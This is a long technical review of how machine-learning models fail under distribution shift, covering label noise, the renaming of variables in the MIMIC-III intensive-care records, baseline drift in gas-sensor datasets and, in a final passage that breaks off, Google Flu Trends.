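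The push goes in one direction, so it harmlessly moves cases with negative scores further from the boundary. The positive scores don't all have to be small. In a corollary, Sanyal and colleagues scale the guaranteed error down to the share of cases with scores low enough to be vulnerable.

The theorem takes the weights as given and does not involve label noise. A separate proposition partly connects label noise to the weights by showing that noisy labels can force the linear interpolator with the smallest weights to have at least one sizeable nuisance weight. Condition 1 requires every nuisance weight in use to be sizeable, so the researchers relied on a simulation for the rest of the argument.

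### When more data lowers accuracy

In the simulated data, one of the 300 features carried the signal and the other 299 were random nuisance features. Sanyal and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels and fitted logistic regressions with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. They measured in-distribution accuracy on new cases with correct labels. For the out-of-distribution test, they shifted the nuisance features by about 0.25 in the direction opposite to each model's learned weights.

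With label noise, in-distribution accuracy rose and out-of-distribution accuracy fell as the training set grew. Without label noise, both rose. Out-of-distribution accuracy fell because a larger training set contains more wrong labels even when the noise rate stays the same. At a 20% noise rate, for example, doubling the set from 300 labels to 600 raises the number of wrong labels from 60 to 120. As the dataset grew, the number of nuisance features the model used and the average size of their weights increased faster at higher noise rates. The extra data also improved the estimate of the signal, so in-distribution accuracy kept rising. For each dataset size, the share of positively scored cases below the theorem's threshold was very close to the measured error.

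Qiao and Low ran a similar simulation, with 3,000 nuisance features, and found that more data reduced every kind of test error despite the label noise. Both results can be right because the tests differed. Qiao and Low measured error on cases where the spurious feature was misleading but left the nuisance features alone, so weight on those features added little error. In the other simulation, the nuisance features themselves shifted in a direction that hurt the model's predictions. That harmful trend can't continue forever in such a small model, because a linear rule with 300 weights can fit only a limited number of arbitrary labels. With far more cases than features, the random errors would average out again.

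### How closely the experiments resemble practice

The simulated shift is the least realistic part of the evidence, because the researchers used the model's weights to construct a shift that opposed them. They also tried shifts at other angles. When the shift was within 45 degrees of directly opposing the weights, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy were negatively correlated. As the angle approached 90 degrees, the correlation became positive. In 300 dimensions, a random direction is nearly always within about ten degrees of a right angle to the weights. An arbitrary shift would therefore rarely reverse the correlation, and a real shift would have to oppose the weights for some systematic reason. Sanyal and colleagues reply that exact right angles are unlikely and that slight opposition is enough for the theorem. That is true if enough nuisance features are in use or the scores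 are low, but in their own simulation slight opposition did not produce a negative correlation.

The satellite experiment is stronger on this point because nobody fitted the later images to the networks' weights. But its region link was planted, and its noise was artificial and heavy. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) studies the detection of unfamiliar images, using image collections with real labelling errors at rates from 9% to 40%. It also discusses how artificial noise differs from human error. People mislabel ambiguous and unusual images more often than clear ones. The paper cites a benchmark in which networks memorised such errors more readily than artificial errors at the same overall rate. Random flips at 50% may therefore exaggerate the amount of noise but understate how easily networks memorise it.

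Early stopping offers protection and takes little effort, but the relation that survived in the satellite experiment was weaker than without noise. Sanyal and colleagues suggest this may be because merely reducing the training error on wrong labels does some harm. In the simulation, a stronger penalty on the weights also helped, raising accuracy both before and after the shift. But at every penalty they tried, the larger noisy datasets still gave lower out-of-distribution accuracy than the smaller ones.

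### Evidence from other datasets

Label noise is not the only cause of a falling line. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found falling lines without adding any noise. On the hospital tissue slides, they retrained the last layer of ten networks and recorded both accuracies after each pass through the data. In nearly all cases, further training raised in-distribution accuracy slightly and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. Plotting all ten networks together at one stage of training hid this pattern, because the networks also differed in overall accuracy. They also found falling lines on four of five further datasets, including one where models classify abstracts of scientific papers from different periods by subject.

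Pooling test cases can also hide the pattern. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which models with better in-distribution accuracy did worse. Across 71,433 chest X-rays from a hospital system that had supplied no training data, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000, it was −0.60. Because a search for negative correlations tends to find some by chance, they checked the subsets on models they had not used in the search. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. On the images that models most often got wrong, the correlation was near zero, so mislabelled or difficult test images do not explain the result.

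In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many popular benchmarks don't include the changes in spurious features that would hurt a model relying on them. On this view, a rising line reflects the choice of test data more than the model. The satellite image results fit this view, since the line turned downwards only after Sanyal and colleagues planted a link in the training data and tested without it.

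Qiao and Low provide the closest independent test of label noise. They took networks pretrained on a large set of photographs and trained them to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background usually matched the bird. Flipping 10% of the training labels lowered accuracy on the worst-affected combination of bird and background from 86.7% to 61.4%. Some training methods that look for features with a stable link to the label had resisted noise well on coloured digits, but here they did no better than ordinary training. Qiao and Low also found that pretrained networks memorised less, probably because they needed fewer training steps, and they suspect that spurious features in real photographs are often harder to learn than colour is in the digits. Their results show that modest noise can badly hurt a pretrained network under a shift, but they did not test whether the ranking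 of models reverses.

If memorised errors cause the damage, correcting the labels should help under both old and new conditions. Wang, Liu and Plummer (2025), in *Noise-Aware Generalization*, tried this with a method that finds and relabels suspicious images. But a correctly labelled image from an unusual environment can look just as suspicious as a mislabelled one. Discarding both risks losing images that determine the boundary between classes. In a test with rotated digits, more than 20% of those images were ambiguous in this way.

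Their method starts with images that the network fits easily early in training, which are usually labelled correctly, and averages the network's features for these images by class and environment. It then gives each suspicious image the label of the closest class average from a different environment. Comparing across environments helps because two photographs may match on colour alone, while a photograph and a sketch of a lion have to match on something closer to the animal's shape. With 30% of the digit labels flipped between similar-looking pairs such as 1 and 7, comparing images only within their own environment left 76% of the labels correct and gave 87.9% out-of-distribution accuracy. Comparing across environments and using only the easily fitted images for the averages raised these figures to 98.1% and 97.8%. On photographs from four sources with naturally occurring label errors, the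 slides for *Noise-Aware Generalization* report that in-distribution accuracy rose from 88.5% with ordinary training to 95.4%, and out-of-distribution accuracy from 84.6% to 89.0%.

The evidence on larger pretrained models is indirect. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used their selected subsets to test models that had been trained to match images with text but not trained further on the task. The correlations were all positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness. The models may have been trained on both sets of images, since many of these datasets are public, or on neither, in which case both were unfamiliar. The models were also not trained on the task's labels, so they could not have memorised the wrong ones.

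## Hospital records that renamed their variables

In 2008, the intensive care units at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced their record system, CareVue, with MetaVision, and the bedside measurements received new identifiers. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045, though its meaning stayed the same. This is the reverse of what happens when a clinic shortens the family history score for Lynch syndrome, which changes the column's meaning but not its name.

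The units' records from 2001 to 2012 form MIMIC-III, a public database that hundreds of machine-learning researchers have used. Bennett, Plečko and colleagues (2021), whose *ricu* software reads intensive care data from several hospitals, point out that anyone looking up heart rate in MIMIC-III has to search for both item numbers. The dates in the database don't show when the numbering changed, because the publishers protected patients by moving each one's dates by a random amount, into years between 2100 and 2200. Most researchers could work out from the item numbers which system a record came from, but not the year of care. They divided the patients into training and test sets at random.

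In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) obtained the true years under a restricted agreement, which let them train models on earlier patients and test them on later ones, as a hospital using such a model would have to do.

### One heart rate, two columns

The study covered 21,877 patients over 15, each on a first intensive care stay of at least 36 hours. A model used the first 24 hours of data to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care (7.4% did) and, as a separate task, whether the stay would exceed three days (47% did). The inputs were a few demographic features and hourly averages of 181 measurements.

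More than 90% of the hourly values were missing because staff run most tests only occasionally. For each measurement, the model therefore received three numbers every hour: the most recent value, an indicator of whether staff had taken the measurement that hour, and the time since they last took it. That makes 543 numbers an hour and about 13,000 for the day.

Wang, McDermott and colleagues (2019) published a later version of the same data pipeline in *MIMIC-Extract* and explained how it fills gaps. The pipeline carries forward the patient's last reading, or uses the patient's own average if there is no earlier reading. If the patient has no readings, it uses the training set average and sets the time since the last measurement to an arbitrary large number.

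Take a model trained on patients from 2001 and 2002, and give it two new patients whose hearts both beat 110 times a minute all day. Under this rule, it would receive roughly the following:

| Input | Patient in 2006 | Patient in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Item 211, value | 110 | 85 (training average) |
| Item 211, measured this hour | yes | no |
| Item 211, time since last reading | 0 | very large |
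| Item 220045, value | placeholder | 110 |
| Item 220045, measured this hour | no | yes |
| Item 220045, time since last reading | very large | 0 |

The correct reading for the 2009 patient is in the data under item 220045, but the model never learned to use that item because it was empty for every training patient. The model relies instead on item 211, which now shows 85 for everyone. Almost every other bedside measurement fails in the same way at the same time.

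The other two numbers can also mislead the model. Under both systems, staff recorded a heart rate in about nine hours out of ten, so the training data contain hardly any patients with no heart rate for a whole day, but after 2008 the old heart rate columns are empty for every patient. For rarer tests, an empty column may make patients look healthier than they are. Lactic acid, a blood marker that rises in shock, has a reading in only about 2% of hours. In the CareVue years, an empty column probably meant that doctors saw no reason to order the test, which is a mildly good sign, but in the MetaVision years the old columns are empty for the sickest patients too.

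A model's dependency on item 211 can break even if the relation between heart rate and death stays the same, because item 211 stands for heart rate only while the hospital runs CareVue.

### How much accuracy the models lost

Nestor and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The 77% for the Lynch model was also an AUROC. They compared four types of model. Two of them, logistic regression and random forests (which average many decision trees), take in the whole day at once. The other two, LSTM and GRU-D, are neural networks that process the hours in order.

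They also compared three training schedules: training once on data from 2001 and 2002, training every year on the previous year alone, and training every year on all the data so far. The table shows the results for predicting death under the third schedule. For the "grouped" inputs, the researchers sorted the 181 raw measurements by hand into 68 clinical concepts, for example merging items 211 and 220045 into one heart rate. The worst loss is the fall in AUROC from 2003, the first test year, to the later year with the lowest AUROC.

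| Model | Raw: random split | Raw: average by year | Raw: worst loss | Grouped: random split | Grouped: average by year | Grouped: worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

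A loss of 0.29 would take a model from 0.85 to 0.56, close to guessing. For length of stay, the random forest's worst loss was 0.10 with raw inputs and 0.03 with grouped ones. The paper leads with these random forest figures, but the other models differ a good deal. On length of stay, logistic regression lost 0.11 with raw inputs and nothing with grouped ones. The LSTM still lost 0.13 on mortality after grouping, so grouping did not protect every model from losses.

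Chance could account for part of the smaller losses, such as the 0.06. At a death rate of 7.4%, there were only about 135 deaths a year on average, so picking the worst of nine later years would show some loss by chance alone. That can't plausibly explain a loss of 0.29, especially since the sharp fall came when the record system changed.

Yearly retraining did not prevent the collapse because, in the first year after a change, all the training data come from before it. *Rethinking clinical prediction* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2018), a shorter paper on the same data, found that random forests trained on the previous year alone had a sudden drop in performance during the change, whereas those trained only on 2001 and 2002 continued to perform poorly. Training on all past data provides more patients than training on one year, but for years after a change, most of them have their readings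 in the old columns.

Of the models trained on all past data, only GRU-D began to recover with raw inputs, and it needed about two years of MetaVision records, a long time for an intensive care unit to wait for better risk scores. GRU-D fills in a missing value by moving it gradually from the last reading towards the average, at a rate learned separately for each input. The other models received the same information about gaps, but only as extra columns. Nestor and colleagues suggest that GRU-D's treatment of missing values helped, which is plausible, but they did not test this by removing that part of the network.

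GRU-D's mortality predictions deteriorated faster for patients on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, than for those with private insurance, although insurance was not an input to the model.

### Why random splits hid the problem

A random split puts patients from both systems in the training and test sets. The model learns to use item 211 for some patients and item 220045 for others, and is tested on the same mixture. It may even be trained on a patient from 2011 and tested on one from 2004, although a model in use could not learn from future patients.

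The random forest with raw inputs had an AUROC of 0.82 on the random split, but averaged 0.76 when the test patients came from later years. With grouped inputs, the figures were 0.86 and 0.85. The yearly models often had fewer training patients, which might explain some of the difference, but this was just as true with grouped inputs, where the gap was small.

Random splits also made the choice between raw and grouped inputs look minor. A developer using a random forest would have seen scores of 0.82 and 0.86, and might reasonably have decided that the difference didn't justify weeks of sorting variables by hand.

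Splitting by date catches only the changes that have already happened. If MIMIC-III had ended in 2007, a careful developer could have trained on the early years, tested on the later ones and found nothing wrong with item 211. *Validation is not enough* (2026) argues more generally that testing clinical AI on a later period estimates performance under conditions like those of that period, and that documentation and information systems keep changing after a model goes into use.

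Hospitals can also monitor the inputs. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration measured how much each input's frequency changed between the first and last years of a period and compared that change with the input's weight in the model. They then retrained the model without the suspect inputs and measured the drift again. An input as heavily used as item 211 would stand out in such a comparison as soon as it became empty.

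### Automatic alternatives

Sorting variables by hand is slow, so Nestor and colleagues tried two automatic methods. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) replaces many inputs with a few weighted sums that capture as much of their variation as possible. They used it to compress the 543 numbers for each hour into 68. In random splits, PCA improved two of the models, raising the AUROC of logistic regression from 0.71 to 0.79 and that of the LSTM from 0.70 to 0.75. When tested on later years, the models did consistently worse with PCA than with the raw inputs.

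A likely reason is that PCA combines columns according to how they vary, regardless of what they mean. A column that is empty throughout training doesn't vary, so it gets no weight in any of the sums, and a reading of 110 in item 220045 is lost before it reaches the model. The emptied columns also change many of the sums at once. The result has no missing values, so it doesn't look wrong. When the training data include both systems, hundreds of values differ between them together, and some of the strongest components may only reflect which system made the record.

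The other method used the items' text descriptions. Software matched each description to concepts in the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical vocabularies, and pooled the items that shared a concept. The method came from an earlier project that used the 2008 change as a stand-in for moving a model between hospitals. According to MIT CSAIL's *Predicting Adverse Events Across Changing Electronic Health Record Systems*, adding the shared concepts gave better predictions of death and long stays than using the system-specific items alone. In the year-by-year tests, the method helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but the random forest and the LSTM did not recover. One description can match several concepts, and two descriptions of the same test may not match the same one, so some old columns may not have been matched to new ones.

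### What expert grouping costs

Merging the heart-rate columns is about as safe as such a merge can be. In Wang and colleagues' data, item 211 has readings in 52% of patient-hours and averages 85.1, while item 220045 has readings in 38% and averages 84.8. The merged variable covers 90% of patient-hours.

Other groups are less uniform. The glucose group combines finger-stick tests with laboratory tests on serum and on whole blood. Within the group for oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen, one item averages 97.0 and another 88.5. The difference may come from the method or from the kind of patient who gets each test. Either way, if the proportion of tests done with each method changes, the merged average will change even if no patient's condition does. Seated height in UK Biobank shifted in this way when the mix of seating boxes changed. Grouping removes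 a severe fault but can introduce a milder one by mixing different definitions under one name.

A new test method does not always cause a detectable shift in the data. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* reports no such shift after two hospitals upgraded to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage. The researchers did detect shifts at another hospital when the number of tests for two other blood markers changed, so in this study how often doctors ordered a test mattered more than a change in the test itself.

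Experts also have to agree on which variables belong together, and they often disagree about derived quantities. Bennett and colleagues list studies of MIMIC-III that found sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in anywhere from 11% to 49% of patients. The range is partly due to studies choosing different patients, but some of it must come from different ways of coding the same definition.

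Nestor and colleagues' 68 groups fit one hospital's two systems, and they say that another system would need a new set, drawn up with clinicians. They also caution that their two tasks are easy ones, on which models improved little as the training data grew tenfold. In the 2018 study, a random forest trained on grouped data from 220 patients from 2001 and 2002 predicted deaths in 2012 with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.74 when trained on 1,982 patients. Harder tasks may depend on details that grouping averages away.

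### When the codes change meaning too

A heart rate is the same quantity whichever number identifies it, but diagnosis codes are harder to merge because a new edition of the code book also changes the categories. In 2015, US hospitals moved from the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9), with about 13,000 codes, to the tenth (ICD-10), with about 68,000.

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, studied the effect at the same Boston hospital, using 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019. They mapped both ICD editions onto common chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system, and trained a separate model for each year to predict death in hospital. Models did best on years from the same side of the change in editions as their training year. The mapping gave the columns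 matching names, but their contents did not fully match. The death rate stayed level, while "Other procedures" and "Cardiovascular system" became less common under ICD-10 and "Imaging" became more common, probably because the new edition classifies some of the same care under other chapters.

The break appeared at 2014, but its timing is less certain than its existence, because the public data place each admission only within a three-year window and the estimated years can be off by one. The conclusions held when the researchers used the three-year windows instead. They also found that the years fell into the same two clusters whether grouped by their data or by model performance, with P values below 0.05 in nearly every test. This match is weaker evidence of a break than the drop in accuracy across the boundary, because any two things that change steadily over twelve years will tend to split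 into an early and a late group.

Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, try to prepare a model for such changes. They fit one model for each past period and one for the present, form weighted mixtures of them, and discard the mixtures that predict poorly on current patients. They then compute the model with the smallest worst-case error across the remaining mixtures. On suicide-risk records from the Mass General Brigham hospitals for 2005 to 2021, which span both the code change and the pandemic, this model was more stable than the alternatives they tested. The method assumes that the future will resemble some mixture of past and present. No model from an earlier period would have given any weight to item 220045, so the method could not have prepared for it unless someone had first merged the columns. Xiong and colleagues did group related diagnosis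 codes before fitting the models.

A shared data standard would spare each research team from doing its own merging. In *Representation Before Training*, Lee, Solo and colleagues (2026) compared the Boston hospital's own codes with a common format for intensive care data that dozens of clinician-scientists had defined. They trained models to predict the next event in a patient's record, then used what the models had learned to forecast the second day in hospital. The common format cut the number of distinct codes and values from 17,752 to 397. Forecasts improved in four of eight groups of outcomes, most clearly for heart rate and blood pressure, but got worse in two, with the AUROC for predicting the start of dialysis falling by 0.05. The format also leaves out some events, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of merging and omission. Lee and colleagues did not test the models across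 a change of system, so it is not yet known whether the format makes them more robust to one.

Someone still has to translate each hospital's records into the standard. *Bridging openEHR and OMOP* (2026) notes that institutions adopting OMOP, one of the most widely used common formats, typically have to build and maintain their own conversion. A hospital that replaces its record system must revise the conversion before the new data reach the model. If the revision leaves out item 220045, the model will again receive an average heart rate for every patient.

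## Gas sensors whose baseline drifted

Models trained on the hospital records learned a sensible dependency that a software change later broke. In a popular set of gas sensor recordings, sensor drift instead created a dependency unrelated to the task. The researchers tested one gas after another over many months while their sensors aged, so a model could identify the gas from the sensor's state before any gas had arrived.

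### How the sensor works

A metal-oxide gas sensor is a heated film, usually of tin dioxide, whose electrical resistance depends on the surrounding air. *A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation* (2026) describes the chemistry. At 200 to 500 °C, oxygen from the air sticks to the film and traps electrons that would otherwise carry current, which raises the resistance. Ethanol, ammonia or carbon monoxide reacts with that oxygen and frees the electrons, so the resistance falls. Because each sensor responds to many gases, engineers combine several types in an array, often called an electronic nose, and train a model to recognise the pattern of responses.

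A gas sensor's *baseline* is its reading in clean air or a reference gas. *Gas-Sensing Performance of M-Doped CuO-Based Thin Films Working at Different Temperatures* distinguishes baseline drift from response drift, which is a change in how strongly the sensor reacts to the same amount of gas.

Ageing and contamination cause both. Long heating makes the film's grains grow. Sulphur compounds and silicone vapours bind permanently to the surface and block the places where gas would react. Humidity also shifts the baseline, from hour to hour and season to season.

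Müller and Sberveglieri (2022), in *Origin of Baseline Drift in Metal Oxide Gas Sensors*, attribute part of the drift to gaps in the crystal where oxygen atoms are missing. Manufacture at high temperature creates these gaps, which supply the electrons that carry the current, and they slowly disappear during use. They estimate that tin dioxide needs about 400 days of continuous operation at 400 °C to settle. In a long test with carbon monoxide, the baseline resistance rose, but the gas still lowered it by roughly the same percentage.

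### Ten gases in separate batches

In 2013, Alexander Vergara and colleagues published 18,000 recordings from 72 sensors in a wind tunnel. They released each of ten gases 20 times at every combination of six distances, three wind speeds and five sensor voltages. Each recording lasts 260 seconds and begins with 20 seconds of clean air before the gas enters the tunnel.

Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Drift in a popular metal oxide sensor dataset reveals limitations*, read the recording times from the file names. The work had taken 16 months, and the gases came in separate batches, sometimes weeks or months apart. Vergara's team had never alternated gases from one recording to the next. Their description of the procedure mentions "a random order", which readers could easily take to include the gases. (Jordi Fonollosa, one of the dataset's creators, is also an author of the 2022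 study.)

The baseline jumped between recording sessions and drifted within some of them. It varied most near the centre line of the tunnel, where the gas was most concentrated, which suggests that exposure to the gases caused some of the drift.

Dennler and colleagues then trained a simple linear classifier on tenth-of-a-second slices of the recordings, using a random 80% of them for training and the rest for testing. On the first slice, 20 seconds before the release, the classifier identified the gas 94.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. From 40 seconds onwards it was right every time, so the gas itself added less than six percentage points of accuracy.

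The usual precaution is to subtract each sensor's first reading from all its later ones. This reduced accuracy at the start to chance, because every sensor then starts at zero. Five seconds in, accuracy was clearly above chance, although there was still no gas in the tunnel. It reached about 80% at 35 seconds and nearly 100% at 40. The 80% is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because some gas may have reached the sensors by then.

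The result at five seconds means that the baseline was still moving, and differently in different batches. Dennler and colleagues suspect that the sensors' slow recovery from earlier exposure contributes to this. Within a batch, the previous recording normally used the same gas, so the clean-air readings may include a fading response to it. A detector's readings before an unexpected leak would not include that response.

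Finally, they reduced the drift as far as the data allowed. They kept only three gases recorded close together in time (methanol, ethylene and butanol), dropped the sensor that drifted most, and switched to a board of sensors with a steadier baseline.

| Data | Accuracy of guessing | Before release | After the gas arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten gases, raw readings | 10% | 94% at the start | 100% |
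| Ten gases, first reading subtracted | 10% | chance at the start, clearly higher by 5 seconds | nearly 100% |
| Three gases, raw readings | 33% | about 75% | barely higher |
| Three gases, first reading subtracted | 33% | slightly above chance | just over 60% |

Only the last row looks like the result of a sound experiment, because accuracy stays near chance until the gas arrives. Its final accuracy was far lower than with the full data, even though three gases should be easier to tell apart than ten. Drift may not explain the whole difference, because the steadier board stood to one side of the centre line and probably received less gas. A better-placed board might have done better than 60%.

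The study found 18 publications that had used the dataset to test gas recognition. None described subtracting the baseline, and at least one reported 100% accuracy.

One of the 18 presented a network modelled on the brain's olfactory bulb. In *Limitations in odour recognition and generalisation in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit*, Dennler, van Schaik and Schmuker (2024) reran its published code on readings taken at 15 seconds, before the gas was released, and the network "recognised" toluene as well as it had with the gas present. In reply, Moyal, Imam and Cleland (2024) accepted that drift had changed the readings at least as much as the gases had. They argued that their result stood because they had only tested whether the network could restore one stored sample per gas after artificial noise had corrupted it. That is a fair defence of the network's ability to restore patterns, but any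 ten distinct patterns would have served for such a test, so it is little evidence that the network can recognise an odour. When Dennler and colleagues trained and tested the network on separate recordings of the same gas, recognition failed. Moyal and colleagues attribute this to concentrations that varied widely between releases.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) used the dataset in *A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition* to test a method for detecting gases that were absent from training. They split the recordings at random and reported an AUROC of 0.998. However, a gas that is new to the model usually also comes from a different recording period, so the method could be detecting an unfamiliar baseline instead of the gas itself. The researchers standardised each sensor's signal, which may remove some of the baseline difference. Running the method on the first 20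 seconds alone would show how much remains.

### Two gases and two months

Suppose gases A and B each halve a sensor's resistance, so its response cannot be used to tell them apart. A laboratory makes 100 recordings of A in January, when the sensor's clean-air resistance is 40 kilohms, and 100 of B in June, when it has risen to 60 kilohms. Individual readings vary slightly around these values.

| Recording | Clean air | With gas | Fall | Ratio |
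|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas A, January (training) | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Gas B, June (training) | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0.5 |
| Gas A, June (in use) | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0.5 |

A model trained on the readings with gas learns to predict B whenever the reading is above 25. A random split puts January recordings of A and June recordings of B in both the training and test sets, so the model scores 100%. When used in June, it predicts B for both gases. A model that used only the clean-air readings, with a threshold of 50, would also score 100%. Two models trained on drifting sensors can therefore have equal scores but make different predictions later.

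The fault is *confounding*: something outside the model's inputs affects both the label and the readings. Here it is the order of testing.

```
                 ┌──► gas released ─────────────────┐
order of tests ──┤                                  ├──► reading
                 └──► date ──► state of the sensor ─┘
```

The laboratory wants the model to use the sensors' response to the gas, rather than the date of the measurement. A random split cannot show which one the model uses, because the two always agree in both halves of the data.

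Subtracting the baseline leaves falls of 20 and 30 kilohms, and a threshold of 25 still separates them perfectly. The clean-air values no longer differ, but the size of the response depends on the month. Dividing by the baseline works better here, because both gases then give 0.5 and accuracy drops to 50%, the right score for a sensor that can't tell them apart. The steady percentage in Müller and Sberveglieri's test suggests division would help with the kind of ageing they studied.

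Dividing by the baseline would not help if contamination had also weakened the sensor, so that by June each gas lowered the resistance by only 40%. The ratios would be 0.5 in January and 0.6 in June, and the model could again distinguish the months. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation*, real drift is neither a simple shift nor a simple rescaling, and sensors in one array drift at different rates. Subtracting the baseline can also remove useful information, because the absolute level may help identify a substance (*LDAC-Net*, 2026).

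### Changing the order of measurement

If the laboratory had tested both gases in random order in both months, the readings near 20 would have been split evenly between A and B, as would those near 30, so no threshold would have done better than guessing. The sensor would have drifted just as much, but the drift would not have predicted the label.

Dennler and colleagues recommend randomising every setting that varies, because Vergara's team had also worked through distances, wind speeds and sensor temperatures in sequence. If switching gases every time is impractical, a laboratory can record several batches of each gas on different dates and test the model on batches from dates not used in training.

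They first recommend measuring a reference gas at short intervals. Clean air shows where the baseline is, while a known amount of a known gas also shows how strongly the sensor responds. In the example, a reference gas that halves the resistance would cause a fall of 20 in January and 30 in June. Multiplying the June falls by two thirds would make them match January's. This correction assumes that the sensor's response to every other gas has changed in the same proportion, which might not be true if one particular substance has poisoned the sensor.

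The test on clean air takes little work to run on existing data. It requires the raw recordings but no knowledge of how the sensors aged, and the recording times help explain a bad result. Dennler and colleagues credit Vergara's team with sharing both the recordings and the times, which few groups in the field do.

The wind-tunnel recordings are still useful for purposes other than identifying the gas. Gas travels in turbulent puffs, which make the sensor signal fluctuate rapidly. Researchers have used these fluctuations, which depend little on the gas, to estimate how far away the source is. Distance was also confounded with time in this dataset, so the stronger evidence is that another group confirmed the result on new recordings.

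### Other drift datasets

*Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015) describes an older dataset made specifically for studying drift, with three years of measurements of six gases by 16 sensors. *A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation* reports that, without correction, a classifier's accuracy fell from 95% to below 60% over that period. The data come in ten batches of uneven length, and *Anchor PCA* (2026) notes that the second combines months 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10. Some of the apparent drift may reflect differences in the concentrations tested in each batch. The public files contain only calculated features, so outsiders cannot repeat the test on clean air.

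Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025), in *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*, released 700 raw recordings from an electronic nose with 62 sensors. On every measurement day over 12 months, they measured ethanol and two concentrations each of diacetyl and 2-phenylethanol, so a model can no longer infer the substance from the date. The baseline still drifted, and its standard deviation over the year was 26% to 41% of its mean, depending on the sensor.

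However, the order within each day was fixed: ethanol, weak and strong diacetyl, ethanol again, then weak and strong 2-phenylethanol. The substance therefore still correlates with the time of day and with whatever was in the tubes just before. The baseline probably gives only a faint clue to the substance, since it varied by only about 0.4% to 1.2% within a day, but subtracting each day's opening baseline could make that clue easier to find. Ethanol can serve as a check because it appears twice in the sequence. If a model can tell the early ethanol samples from the later ones, it is responding to something other than the substance.

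Saarland University's *Lab Calibrations of MOS Gas Sensors* comes closer to the recommended design. The laboratory exposed its sensors to 200 randomised gas mixtures, left them in an office for more than a year and then ran another 200. It chose each gas's concentration independently, so the concentration of one gas doesn't help predict that of another. Each round took less than a week, so the sensors had little time to age during it. The second round omitted carbon monoxide and ethyl acetate, so testing a model trained on the first round against the second involves a slightly different task as well as older sensors.

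Randomising is harder with patients because they arrive when they are ill. In *Breath-Dx*, Poddiakov, Kruzhilov and colleagues (2026) collected breath samples from 1,234 people over 13 weeks and compared ten methods for detecting eight diseases. Compared with a random split, testing on patients from different weeks than the training patients lowered every method's AUROC by 0.05 to 0.12. The split by week does not always imitate future use. For diabetes, the test weeks are the first three, so most of the training patients came later.

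Tuberculosis is the hardest case because all the tuberculosis patients gave their samples in the last two weeks, at a second hospital where the only other participants were healthy. A model could learn to recognise the hospital or the state of the sensors in those weeks instead of the disease, and splitting the data by week cannot test how well it would do on tuberculosis patients from the first hospital. Age alone gave an AUROC of 0.80 for tuberculosis, at least as high as the sensor models'.

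## Inputs and labels redefined over time: flu searches, software flaws and train delays

A laboratory can check a drifting gas sensor against a reference gas. It is harder to notice when a count of internet searches starts to reflect something new, or when the word "delayed" starts to apply to different trains. The input changed in Google's flu estimates, and the label changed in records of software flaws. In the Dutch train data, the threshold for counting a train as delayed stayed the same while conditions changed.

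### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began using web searches to estimate what share of visits to US doctors were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) calculates this share from doctors' reports but publishes it one to two weeks late, whereas Google's estimates were a day old.

To choose the searches in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues took the 50 million most common queries in the US, counted each one weekly from 2003, and divided the count by all searches in the same place that week. They then compared each query separately with the CDC's figures in nine regions and ranked the queries by correlation. Adding together the top 45 gave the best fit on weeks they had held back. All 45 concerned flu or related illnesses and remedies, although the procedure used no information about what the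 words meant. Of the next 55, 19 had nothing to do with flu, including some about high school basketball, which is played in the same months as flu season.

The final model was a single line:

$$\operatorname{logit} I(t) = \alpha\,\operatorname{logit} Q(t) + \varepsilon$$

Here $I(t)$ is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness in week $t$, $Q(t)$ is the share of searches that use one of the 45 queries, and $\operatorname{logit} p$ means $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The model used one value of $\alpha$ for the whole country. Because its only input is the combined share of these searches, any rise in that share raises the estimate, whatever the cause. Over 42 later weeks, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that a panic or a drug recall could still cause a false alert.

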